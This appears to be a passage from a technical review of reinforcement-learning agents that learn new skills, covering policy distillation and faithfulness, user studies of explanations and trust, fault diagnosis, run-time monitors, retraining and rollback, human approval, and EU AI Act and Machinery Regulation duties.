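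A copy can also succeed at the task while moving differently from the original. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network was trained to balance a pole on a cart, and a tree copied from it kept the pole balanced in all 50 test episodes. The network made fine, smooth corrections, but the tree switched rapidly between a few levels of force, and the pole rocked between two angles. An auditor who used the tree to explain the network's movements would get them wrong.

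High agreement can also be trivial. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted trees and two kinds of regression to networks that play Atari games, and found that trees generally did best. One of its *Ms. Pac-Man* networks took the same action throughout the recorded games, so a tree with no tests would agree with it perfectly. The trees and regressions take as input 16 features that another network extracts from the screen, so a readable test on one of those features still needs interpretation.

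Faithfulness is not a problem if the tree itself runs the agent, because there is no hidden policy behind it. Whether the tree performs well enough depends on the task. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 small policies to expert networks. The small policies almost always matched the experts on simple control tasks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they performed worse than the experts on average, and none solved *Seaquest*. Copying worked better when the small policy acted during training and the expert labelled the states it reached. Otherwise, the small policy trains only on states the expert visits, so it has no examples to follow once a mistake takes it outside them. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a tree in the same way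 and uses it to produce explanations in ordinary language.

Kohler and colleagues also measured readability without human readers, using a program's length and the time it takes to compute one action. The two measures can rank policies differently. Farooq and Iqbal's trees contain about 1,800 tests, but no decision requires more than 15 of them. An auditor could trace one collision through such a tree in a few minutes, but couldn't realistically read the whole tree to find every collision it might cause.

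SPOTTER's skills may be small enough to learn as programs. Sarathy and colleagues suggest learning programs instead of policies so that a skill would still work after the door moves. Such a program would also be easier to read than a Q-table.

### What explanations do for people

Sreedharan and colleagues had students play a version of the box-pushing game *Sokoban* in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing. After a failed move, one group read which precondition was missing, and the other saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that matter most to an agent's decision. The 23 students who read the precondition took 44 seconds on average to finish, and the 25 who saw the map took 134. These figures exclude 12 other responses from students who hadn't reported looking at the explanation. The result shows that naming the missing condition helps people do the task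 themselves, but not that they understood an agent.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gave participants a decision tree and had them work out its next action in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The study scored their answers against the tree, so it tested whether people can read the tree, not whether they can predict the network. The researchers chose this tree partly because it had outperformed the network. To play better, the tree must sometimes act differently from the network, which makes it a less faithful account of the network's behaviour.

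Other studies come closer to auditing. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants predicted the behaviour of a team of agents more accurately when the explanations covered uncertain events as well as certain ones. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students looked for the event that made a faulty driving agent change its behaviour. Eight could query the agent's behaviour and five saw a fixed summary. These groups are too small for a firm comparison.

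*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 people. Participants watched four videos of an agent struggling to make coffee and had to identify what someone had changed in its surroundings. In one video, something obstructed an object that the agent needed, much like the ball at the door. Everyone saw snapshots of the run, and the 37 people in the treatment group also saw what the agent would have had to observe to act correctly. The treatment group understood the causes of the failures significantly better than the other participants and reported more trust, more satisfaction and less mental effort.

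### More trust in an agent that fails

The increase in trust is a concern because Singh and colleagues' agent failed in every scenario. Although the explanations improved understanding, they could do harm if people who trust the agent more also rely on it more, which Lee and See would call overtrust.

Some participants may have been rating the error report instead of the agent, since one item in the trust questionnaire measures wariness of "the tool". It's also possible that the extra trust was justified. Singh and colleagues hope that people will use such explanations to control an agent by changing its surroundings. Someone who knows that the agent fails when an object is obstructed can clear the way first, and then has good reason to expect success. We can't tell from the trial which interpretation is right, because participants gave ratings and weren't asked to choose whether to use the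 agent.

Winikoff's study shows that explanations don't always raise trust. After he excluded inattentive or inconsistent responses, 104 people remained. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone that both behaved correctly, and received contrastive explanations, full explanations or none.

| Explanation | Median trust in the pancake robot, out of 5 | Median trust in the drone, out of 5 |
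|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 to 3.17 | 3.0 to 3.17 |

The ranges are there because the paper gives the two medians for full explanations in a different order in two places. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones, but neither produced significantly more or less trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none. Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. He also cites earlier work by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation.

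More trust was the right response to Winikoff's systems and probably the wrong one to Singh's agent. A study that measures only the level of trust therefore can't distinguish a helpful explanation from a merely persuasive one. To do that, a study has to show people both correct and faulty behaviour and have them decide when to rely on the system. Existing studies use parts of this design. *xSRL* (2024) showed participants an agent that succeeded, failed under attack and then succeeded with a safety patch. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) had people rate plans and accept or reject some of them.

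None of these studies tested a system that chooses its own skills, and no published study seems to have done so. They also didn't directly measure whether explanations make people rely more on a faulty system. They therefore don't show whether a readable plan makes people overrate an unreliable skill.

### Tracing a collision with the ball

In a hypothetical version of SPOTTER's puzzle, learned policies carry out all the operators and the agent can push a ball by walking into it. The agent has moved the ball and picked up the key. The planner's log lists blocked(door) as false. The agent heads for the door and runs into the ball.

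A contrastive explanation of the plan would be that the agent went to the door instead of moving the ball again because the door was already clear. That is a faithful account of the planner's reasoning, but it doesn't reveal which part of the system failed. To find out, a tester saves the raw states when the agent set off and when it hit the ball, along with the versions of all the components. The following tests then separate the possible faults:

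1. Look up where the ball was when the agent set off, using the simulator's own record or a second sensor. If the ball was in front of the door and the detector reported the door as clear, the fault is a detector error.
2. If the ball was in front of the door but the detector reported this correctly or never ran, the planner must have taken the fact from the stated effects of the ball-moving operator. That operator's description is false.
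3. If the door was clear, run the same policies from the same saved state in both the training version of the world and the current one. If the agent reaches the door without a collision only in the training version, the world has changed. Balls may now roll, for instance.
4. If the agent hits the ball in both versions, search for any route to the door that avoids the ball. If there is none, the operator for going to the door lacks a precondition, so its description is false.
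5. If there is such a route, compute the training reward for it and for the run with the collision. If the clean route scores higher, the policy is weak, because it hasn't learned what the reward favours. If the collision scores as high or higher, the goal is wrong.

The last test matters because the two faults look the same to an observer, but more training can fix only one of them. SPOTTER's discounting favours shorter routes, so if the clean route takes 12 steps and pushing through the ball takes nine, the collision scores higher (0.923 against 0.895). Further training would then only make the agent push the ball more consistently.

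The check of the detector comes first because the planner's facts depend on it. The check for whether the world has changed comes before the tests of the skill because the skill may have worked in the world it was trained for.

The tester should confirm each finding by correcting only the suspected part and running the plan again. If the detector was wrong, for example, the tester gives the planner only the correct facts. The planner should then deal with the ball before it sends the agent to the door. If the agent still hits the ball, there is a second fault and the tests continue. Faults can also share a cause. A detector that learned from pictures of blue balls may miss a red one, in which case the world has changed and the detector is also wrong.

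If the environment involves chance, the tester has to repeat each run and compare success rates. A skill that works 97% of the time will fail about once in 33 attempts even when nothing new is wrong, so a single collision may only reflect a failure rate that the builder had already accepted.

A further test can help locate the weakness in a policy. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) starts from one action in a discrete world and searches for the connected neighbouring states in which the policy would do the same. It also finds the smallest change that would alter the action. The method examines the policy directly, so there is no copy to check for faithfulness. If the agent steps forward wherever the ball lies, the policy is ignoring the ball. If moving the ball by one cell makes the agent turn, the policy responds to the ball but handles this position badly, and the builder knows where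 to add practice.

SPOTTER makes none of these distinctions. Whatever the cause, it starts exploring and training when the detected facts don't satisfy the next operator's preconditions or, at the end of the plan, the goal. It doesn't detect a collision that leaves the checked facts unchanged.

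## Monitoring, changing and approving skills after deployment

A system that learns missing skills changes when someone repairs a fault, but it also changes when nothing is broken, because any new goal can lead to an impasse and more training. A test report describes the system only as it was on the day of the test, so the builder needs checks that run during every use and a rule for when to test again.

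### Checks before, during and after a skill

A run-time monitor is a program that watches the agent at work and can interrupt it. Some of its checks come straight from the operator's preconditions and effects, which the pogo-stick agent already compares with what it observes. These don't cover the time in between, so the builder has to add limits. For the skill that moves the ball, the checks could look like this:

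| When | Check | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | A fresh reading from the detector shows every precondition | Don't start; update the facts and plan again |
| During the run | The skill is within its time limit | Stop and plan again from the current state |
| During the run | The emergency exit is clear and contact forces are low | Stop and call a person |
| After the end | The detector reports the door as clear and the other effects as true | Record a failure and don't start the next skill |

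The builder can base the time limit on earlier tests. If the slowest successful test run took 40 steps, a limit of 60 leaves room for variation and still stops a wandering agent. The builder also has to decide what "stop" means for each skill. A robot that freezes while holding a ball in front of the exit is no safer than before, so it may first have to put the ball down somewhere harmless.

HyGOAL, the robot-arm system of Lorang and colleagues, uses the check on effects to determine whether a skill has worked. It can store several skills for the same operator and tries them in order of priority until the detector reports the operator's effects. As the algorithm is written, each attempt begins wherever the last one stopped. If the arm drops the can partway through an attempt, the next skill may begin in a position it was not trained to start from, so a monitor should recheck the start condition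 before every attempt.

The facts also need a time stamp. When HyGOAL's detector can't match an observation to any symbolic state, the agent keeps the last state it recognised. This avoids confusion over a single bad reading, but a check can then pass on facts that are no longer true. A monitor should treat an unrecognised scene as "unknown" and block any skill from starting if its preconditions can't be confirmed.

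Frequent checks also raise more false alarms. If a monitor raises a false alarm at one step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 63% of runs that last 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Requiring two or three bad readings in a row reduces false alarms, but the delay may be too long for a fast-moving arm.

### A check that relies on the gripper

The checks above depend on the detector, which may be the least reliable part of the system. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that doesn't use camera images. The robot arm is controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns an instruction and camera images into movements. A fixed grammar splits the instruction into stages such as "pick up the black bowl" and "place the black bowl in the drawer". A small classifier judges when a stage is finished, but for some stages the system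 moves on only if the gripper confirms it.

A pick-up counts only if the gripper has been commanded to close and its fingers are still apart, which means something is between them. A placement counts only if the gripper held something during the stage and then opened. Anyone can check these rules against the log, and the network can't satisfy them just by misreading an image.

In 500 simulated test runs with the gripper rule, the system moved to a new stage 940 times. The simulator confirmed the finished stage within 24 steps in 68.2% of these cases, compared with 23.2% without the rule. The rule made the record of progress much more accurate but had little effect on task success. The success rate was 40.6% with the rule and 39.0% without it, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero.

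Zhu and colleagues call the transitions "certified", but almost a third of them had no matching result in the simulator within that time. The rule shows that the gripper is holding something, but it could be the wrong object. Opening, closing and pushing have no gripper rule and depend on the classifier and a minimum waiting time. The system also can't return to an earlier stage, so if it leaves one too soon, the rest of the plan continues from a false assumption.

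### Harm that passes every check

The planner has no predicate for the vase beside the door, so if the agent knocks it over while moving the ball, the log will still record a success.

A monitor that compares the facts only before and after a run also misses temporary harm. If the agent blocks a second door for ten seconds and then clears it, the comparison shows no change. Slow wear is hard to see in single runs. A gripper that loses its hold a little more often each week may pass every check on effects, because the skill retries until it succeeds.

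A missing stage in the plan can have the same result. Zhu and colleagues gave their robot a reworded instruction to put a bowl in a drawer and make sure the drawer was closed. The grammar produced stages for picking up and placing the bowl, but none for closing the drawer. The robot still completed the task, presumably because the network also receives the full instruction. A person following the plan would not have known that the robot was about to close the drawer, and the monitor had no stage in which to check that it closed.

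Some measurements can reveal damage to objects that the planner has no predicates for. Breaking a vase, for example, usually involves an impact that a force sensor or microphone may register. The monitor can compare force, noise, energy use and running time with the values from test runs and save the recording when one of them is unusual. People who work near the robot also need a simple way to report damage, because sensors miss some harm. Each report should lead to a new predicate, a new limit or a decision to restrict the skill, because the existing checks would miss the same harm again.

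### How a change can undo earlier tests

When a neural network trains on a new task, it can lose the ability to do an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because both tasks use the same weights, and training adjusts them for the new one.

HyGOAL limits the problem by storing each new skill beside the old ones. It can start a new policy from a copy of the most recent one, but the original stays in the library. Lorang and colleagues tested both ways of starting on the five changes to the can-moving task, introduced one after another:

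| Change | Success, new policy | Success, copied policy | Training steps, new policy | Training steps, copied policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hole | 41% | 61% | 398,000 | 340,000 |
| Elevated | 91% | 51% | 166,000 | 234,000 |
| Obstacle | 38% | 34% | 390,000 | 362,000 |
| Locked door | 90% | 51% | 138,000 | 282,000 |
| Light off | 80% | 30% | 264,000 | 410,000 |

Copying helped with the hole but lowered success on the other four changes. The runs varied widely, so the exact differences are uncertain. The researchers attribute the lower success to agents sometimes having to unlearn old behaviour before they can adapt. Their scores cover each new change after training but not a return to earlier changes, so they can't show whether the robot forgot anything. Lorang lists forgetting among the problems that motivate his combined architecture but reports only training time and success on the new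 tests.

Even when skills are stored separately, a new skill may run in situations where an older one used to work. HyGOAL chooses a skill using the symbolic facts about a situation. If the detector has no predicate for a pole that blocks the arm, scenes with and without the pole can have identical symbolic facts, and HyGOAL will treat two skills as equally suitable. If the new skill runs, the operator has the same name and description as before, but its success rate was measured on a different policy.

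Changes to shared components cause a similar problem. If Lorang's driving system trains new low-level control and an existing skill then uses it, the skill's old test results no longer describe how the car will behave, even though nobody retrained the skill.

Adding an operator can also invalidate earlier tests, even if the old skills stay the same. SPOTTER's four original skills can form up to 16 ordered pairs, counting repeats, and a fifth skill raises this to 25. Preconditions rule out some of the nine new pairs, but the rest are untested handovers. Once the agent can clear the doorway, it can reach the far room in situations where it used to be stuck, so the skill for going to an object may start among furniture that was not in its tests. The new operator may also give the planner its first route to a storeroom, and people may have relied on that room being out of reach.

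### What NS-VLA retrains and what still needs testing

Zhu and colleagues list what their system must retrain when a task contains something new. Their list covers only training, so the last column below adds what a tester should check.

| What is new | What NS-VLA retrains | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| An object, a support or a spatial relation | Nothing | Whether the existing skills handle it without damage |
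| Wording that the grammar can split | Nothing | Whether the plan contains everything the person asked for |
| Wording that the grammar can't split | Nothing; the network receives the whole instruction | The whole task, because there are no stages to monitor |
| An operation | A grammar rule, the splitting of its demonstrations into stages, and supervised training | The new operation and every old one that shares the network |

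The first line shows why "no retraining" is a poor reason to skip a test. The grammar accepts any text as an object's name, so an instruction remains valid when "tin" is replaced with "glass", and the software doesn't need to change. But the grip that suits a tin may break a glass.

Adding an operation is riskier, since all seven operations in NS-VLA's vocabulary share one network. The experiments don't include adding an operation to a finished system and retesting the old ones, but they do include a similar change. After supervised training, the robot practised in simulation, and the researchers updated the network with its successful runs. On the same 500 test runs, 105 failures became successes, for a net gain of 62, so 43 of the 141 earlier successes (about 30%) must have become failures. Some of these may be due to chance, but they occurred even though the robot was practising the tasks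 that the test covers.

Zhu and colleagues call this stage safe because the version they select never scores below the starting version on validation. However, validation uses five starting states per task and compares averages, so a new version can score higher and still fail in a whole group of situations that the starting version handled and a customer depends on.

Retraining can also go wrong when the task has not changed. The researchers trained the underlying network three times on the long tasks with the same data and method, varying only the random seed. The three resulting networks succeeded in 0%, 42.5% and 45.5% of the test runs. A builder who retrains a skill the same way as before therefore has to test the result as if it were new.

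### Versions, retests and rollback

A procedure for changing skills has to find the plans that a change affects and make it possible to return to the earlier state. One workable order is:

1. Save a complete version. It includes the predicates, detector, operators, policies, shield, time limits and planner. Saving the training code isn't enough, since another run may produce a different policy.
2. Compare plans. Give the planner the same list of goals with the old and new libraries, and mark every plan that is new, has changed or uses a changed part. The list should include goals that ought to be impossible.
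3. Compare runs. Start both versions from the same states and count lost successes separately from new ones.
4. Test the marked plans from beginning to end, including the new handovers between skills.
5. Release the new version in one place, under supervision, with a rule for withdrawing it.
6. Return to the saved version if the rule applies, and keep the records of the failed release.

The second step includes impossible goals for cases like the storeroom. If the planner finds a route where it found none before, a person can decide whether to allow that route before the robot takes it.

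The number of paired runs determines how small a loss the tester can find. If a change breaks 2% of the cases that used to work, a random sample of 149 such cases has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹) of including at least one broken case, while a sample of 20 has only a 33% chance. If some situations matter more than others, the tester should include them deliberately instead of relying on random sampling.

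Limited release has similar statistics. Suppose the builder withdraws a skill after its second failure in the first 20 uses, and failures are independent:

| True success rate | Chance that the rule withdraws the skill |
|---|---|
| 97% | 12% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 80% | 93% |

The rule catches a badly damaged skill but often misses a moderate decline. It's useful as a last check after testing, but a poor replacement for testing. A single case of serious harm should end the release, regardless of the count.

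Rolling back a skill requires restoring the old policy together with its own operator and detector, because the new operator may list effects that the old policy can't produce. Removing the new skill can also leave the robot stuck, for example if it has moved a ball to enter a room and another ball now blocks its way out. The monitor should therefore let the robot finish or safely abandon its current task before switching versions. Rollback also doesn't undo physical changes, such as a broken vase or used materials.

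When a system learns missing skills, rolling one back can cause the system to learn it again. Rollback removes the new operator, so the planner reaches the same impasse as before, which restarts training. To prevent this, the builder should block that learning task, store the reason for the withdrawal with the subgoal, and require a person to lift the block.

### When a person should approve

A builder can ask for approval at several points. The earliest is before training, when the system has a diagnosis, a subgoal and a reward but no skill yet. A reviewer can then stop the system from learning to get past a barrier that someone put there on purpose. This is also the only approval that prevents harm during practice, so it matters most when the robot trains in the real world.

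If approval waits until just before the skill joins the library, the reviewer has far more evidence, including test runs, side effects and the plans that the operator makes possible. Approval at this stage can't undo anything that happened in training, but this matters little for a skill trained in a simulator, and one late review may be enough.

Requiring approval only for certain kinds of skill saves time. The builder might require it for any skill that opens doors, uses tools or works near people, and let the system add other skills once they pass their tests. This fits the scheduling design, in which people name the subtasks before training. When the system discovers skills itself, it has to classify each one by its stated effects, so a skill that clears a doorway may look harmless. A safer rule is to list the kinds of skill that may skip review and send everything else to a person.

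Whether to wait for a review depends on what the robot would do in the meantime. Suppose a review takes two days, in which the robot would use the skill 50 times. If one use in 1,000 causes damage of €10,000, the expected damage is

50 × 0.001 × €10,000 = €500

If waiting costs €200 in lost work, a review needs at least a 40% chance of catching the problem to be worthwhile, since 0.4 × €500 = €200. The calculation leaves out later uses, and including them would favour the review. It also assumes a known rate of damage, which nobody has for a new skill. When the possible harm includes an injury, uncertainty about the rate is a reason to wait.

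Small changes need a separate approval rule. SPOTTER produced thousands of operators for one policy, and a reviewer who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. Narrower preconditions only restrict where the agent uses a skill, so the system can usually accept them after automatically checking the affected plans. Wider preconditions, new effects or a retrained policy should go back to the reviewer.

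### What a reviewer can learn from the operator alone

One policy might clear a ball from the doorway by carrying it to a free corner, and another by kicking it across the room. Both start from the same facts and end with the doorway clear, so they have the same operator. A reviewer who sees only the operator's description can't choose between them.

Without watching the skill, the reviewer can reject an effect that conflicts with a prohibition, question a precondition with no obvious purpose and use the planner to find which new goals the operator makes reachable. But the operator's description doesn't include the skill's success rate, the route it takes, the forces it applies or the condition of anything that has no predicate.

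A reviewer who reads only the operator has almost no chance of catching a danger in how the skill moves. In the example above, such a review would cost €200 and prevent very little. Reviewers should also have the counts from testing, the list of side effects, and recordings of failures, slow runs and a random selection of ordinary runs. If the learning system chose the recordings, it could leave out the runs that matter. Zhu and colleagues suggest the move from one plan stage to the next as a natural point for people to intervene. This is a good time to pause a robot, provided the person can see the scene as well as the name of the next stage.

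### European law on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has been in force since August 2024, but as of October 2026 its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. For stand-alone high-risk uses, such as employment or critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

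Once they apply, the Act's duties cover much of what this kind of system needs:

| Subject | Duty for a high-risk system | Use for a learned skill |
|---|---|---|
| Records (Article 12) | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life | Log each impasse, training run, version and use |
| Transparency (Article 13) | Instructions must let users interpret and use the system properly, and must describe changes planned in advance | Explain what the robot may learn and where |
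| Human oversight (Article 14) | People must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it | Provide a safe stop and warn about untested skills |
| Continued learning (Article 15) | Developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs | Check that the agent's own mistakes don't become training data |
| Changes (Articles 3 and 43) | A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment | Decide before release which changes the assessment covers |

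A conformity assessment shows whether a product meets the legal requirements. A modification is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, the Act doesn't count a change as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each new skill, so a builder who wants that safeguard has to add it.

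Most robots that move around a workplace are also machinery, for which the Omnibus made a larger change. It moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. High-risk AI in Section A products must meet the Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, according to the Omnibus's recitals, the sector's own law governs most matters and will "in due course" include corresponding requirements. In a memorandum for the Northern Ireland Assembly, the UK government adds that the European Commission must write these into the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation.

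The Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230) starts to apply on 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on the same day, as another document at the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. In the form adopted in 2023, it already addresses machines with "self-evolving behaviour":

- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that it can foresee from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
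- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine.
- Safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour need an assessment by an independent body.

Under the Regulation's own definition, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's duties.

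### A robot that learns to clear a doorway on site

Suppose a company sells a delivery robot in March 2027. In June, a box blocks a door at a customer's warehouse, and the robot learns a skill for moving it. The Machinery Regulation applies to this robot, but the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly unless the robot has a separate use that the Act lists as high-risk.

The stricter rules for safety components probably don't cover the new skill. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes systems that serve only automation or convenience, and moving a box is automation. A learned detector that stops the robot when someone comes close would meet the definition. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) likewise describes the Regulation as the main framework for AI with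 a safety function in a machine. The learned safeguard is therefore subject to closer legal scrutiny than the learned skill that may create the danger. The risk assessment for the whole machine still covers the skill, but only as far as the manufacturer could foresee it.

It is harder to decide whether the manufacturer planned the change. If the robot had a fixed list of subtasks, the manufacturer could have named and assessed each one before the sale. It can't do this for skills the robot discovers, but it can document limits. For example, the robot may learn to push boxes of up to 5 kg at walking pace inside marked areas, and may use the skill only after it passes specified tests. This is a reasonable way to plan for unknown skills, but it is uncertain whether an authority would accept a description of a whole class of skills as a planned change.

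If the robot instead learns to tip boxes off a high shelf, the skill is outside those limits and creates a new hazard. If the warehouse then needs new guards that require changes to the robot's safety controls, the new skill could be a substantial modification. It's less clear who made the modification, since the manufacturer supplied the learner, the customer set the goal and the robot trained itself. The contract of sale should settle who may switch on learning and who approves the result, although it can't remove legal duties.

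The limits on task and movement space also apply while the robot practises, because a robot exploring at random in a working warehouse is already in service. A shield could enforce the marked areas during and after training. If the manufacturer can't show that the shield works during training, it should train the skill in a simulator and deliver it to the warehouse as a tested update.
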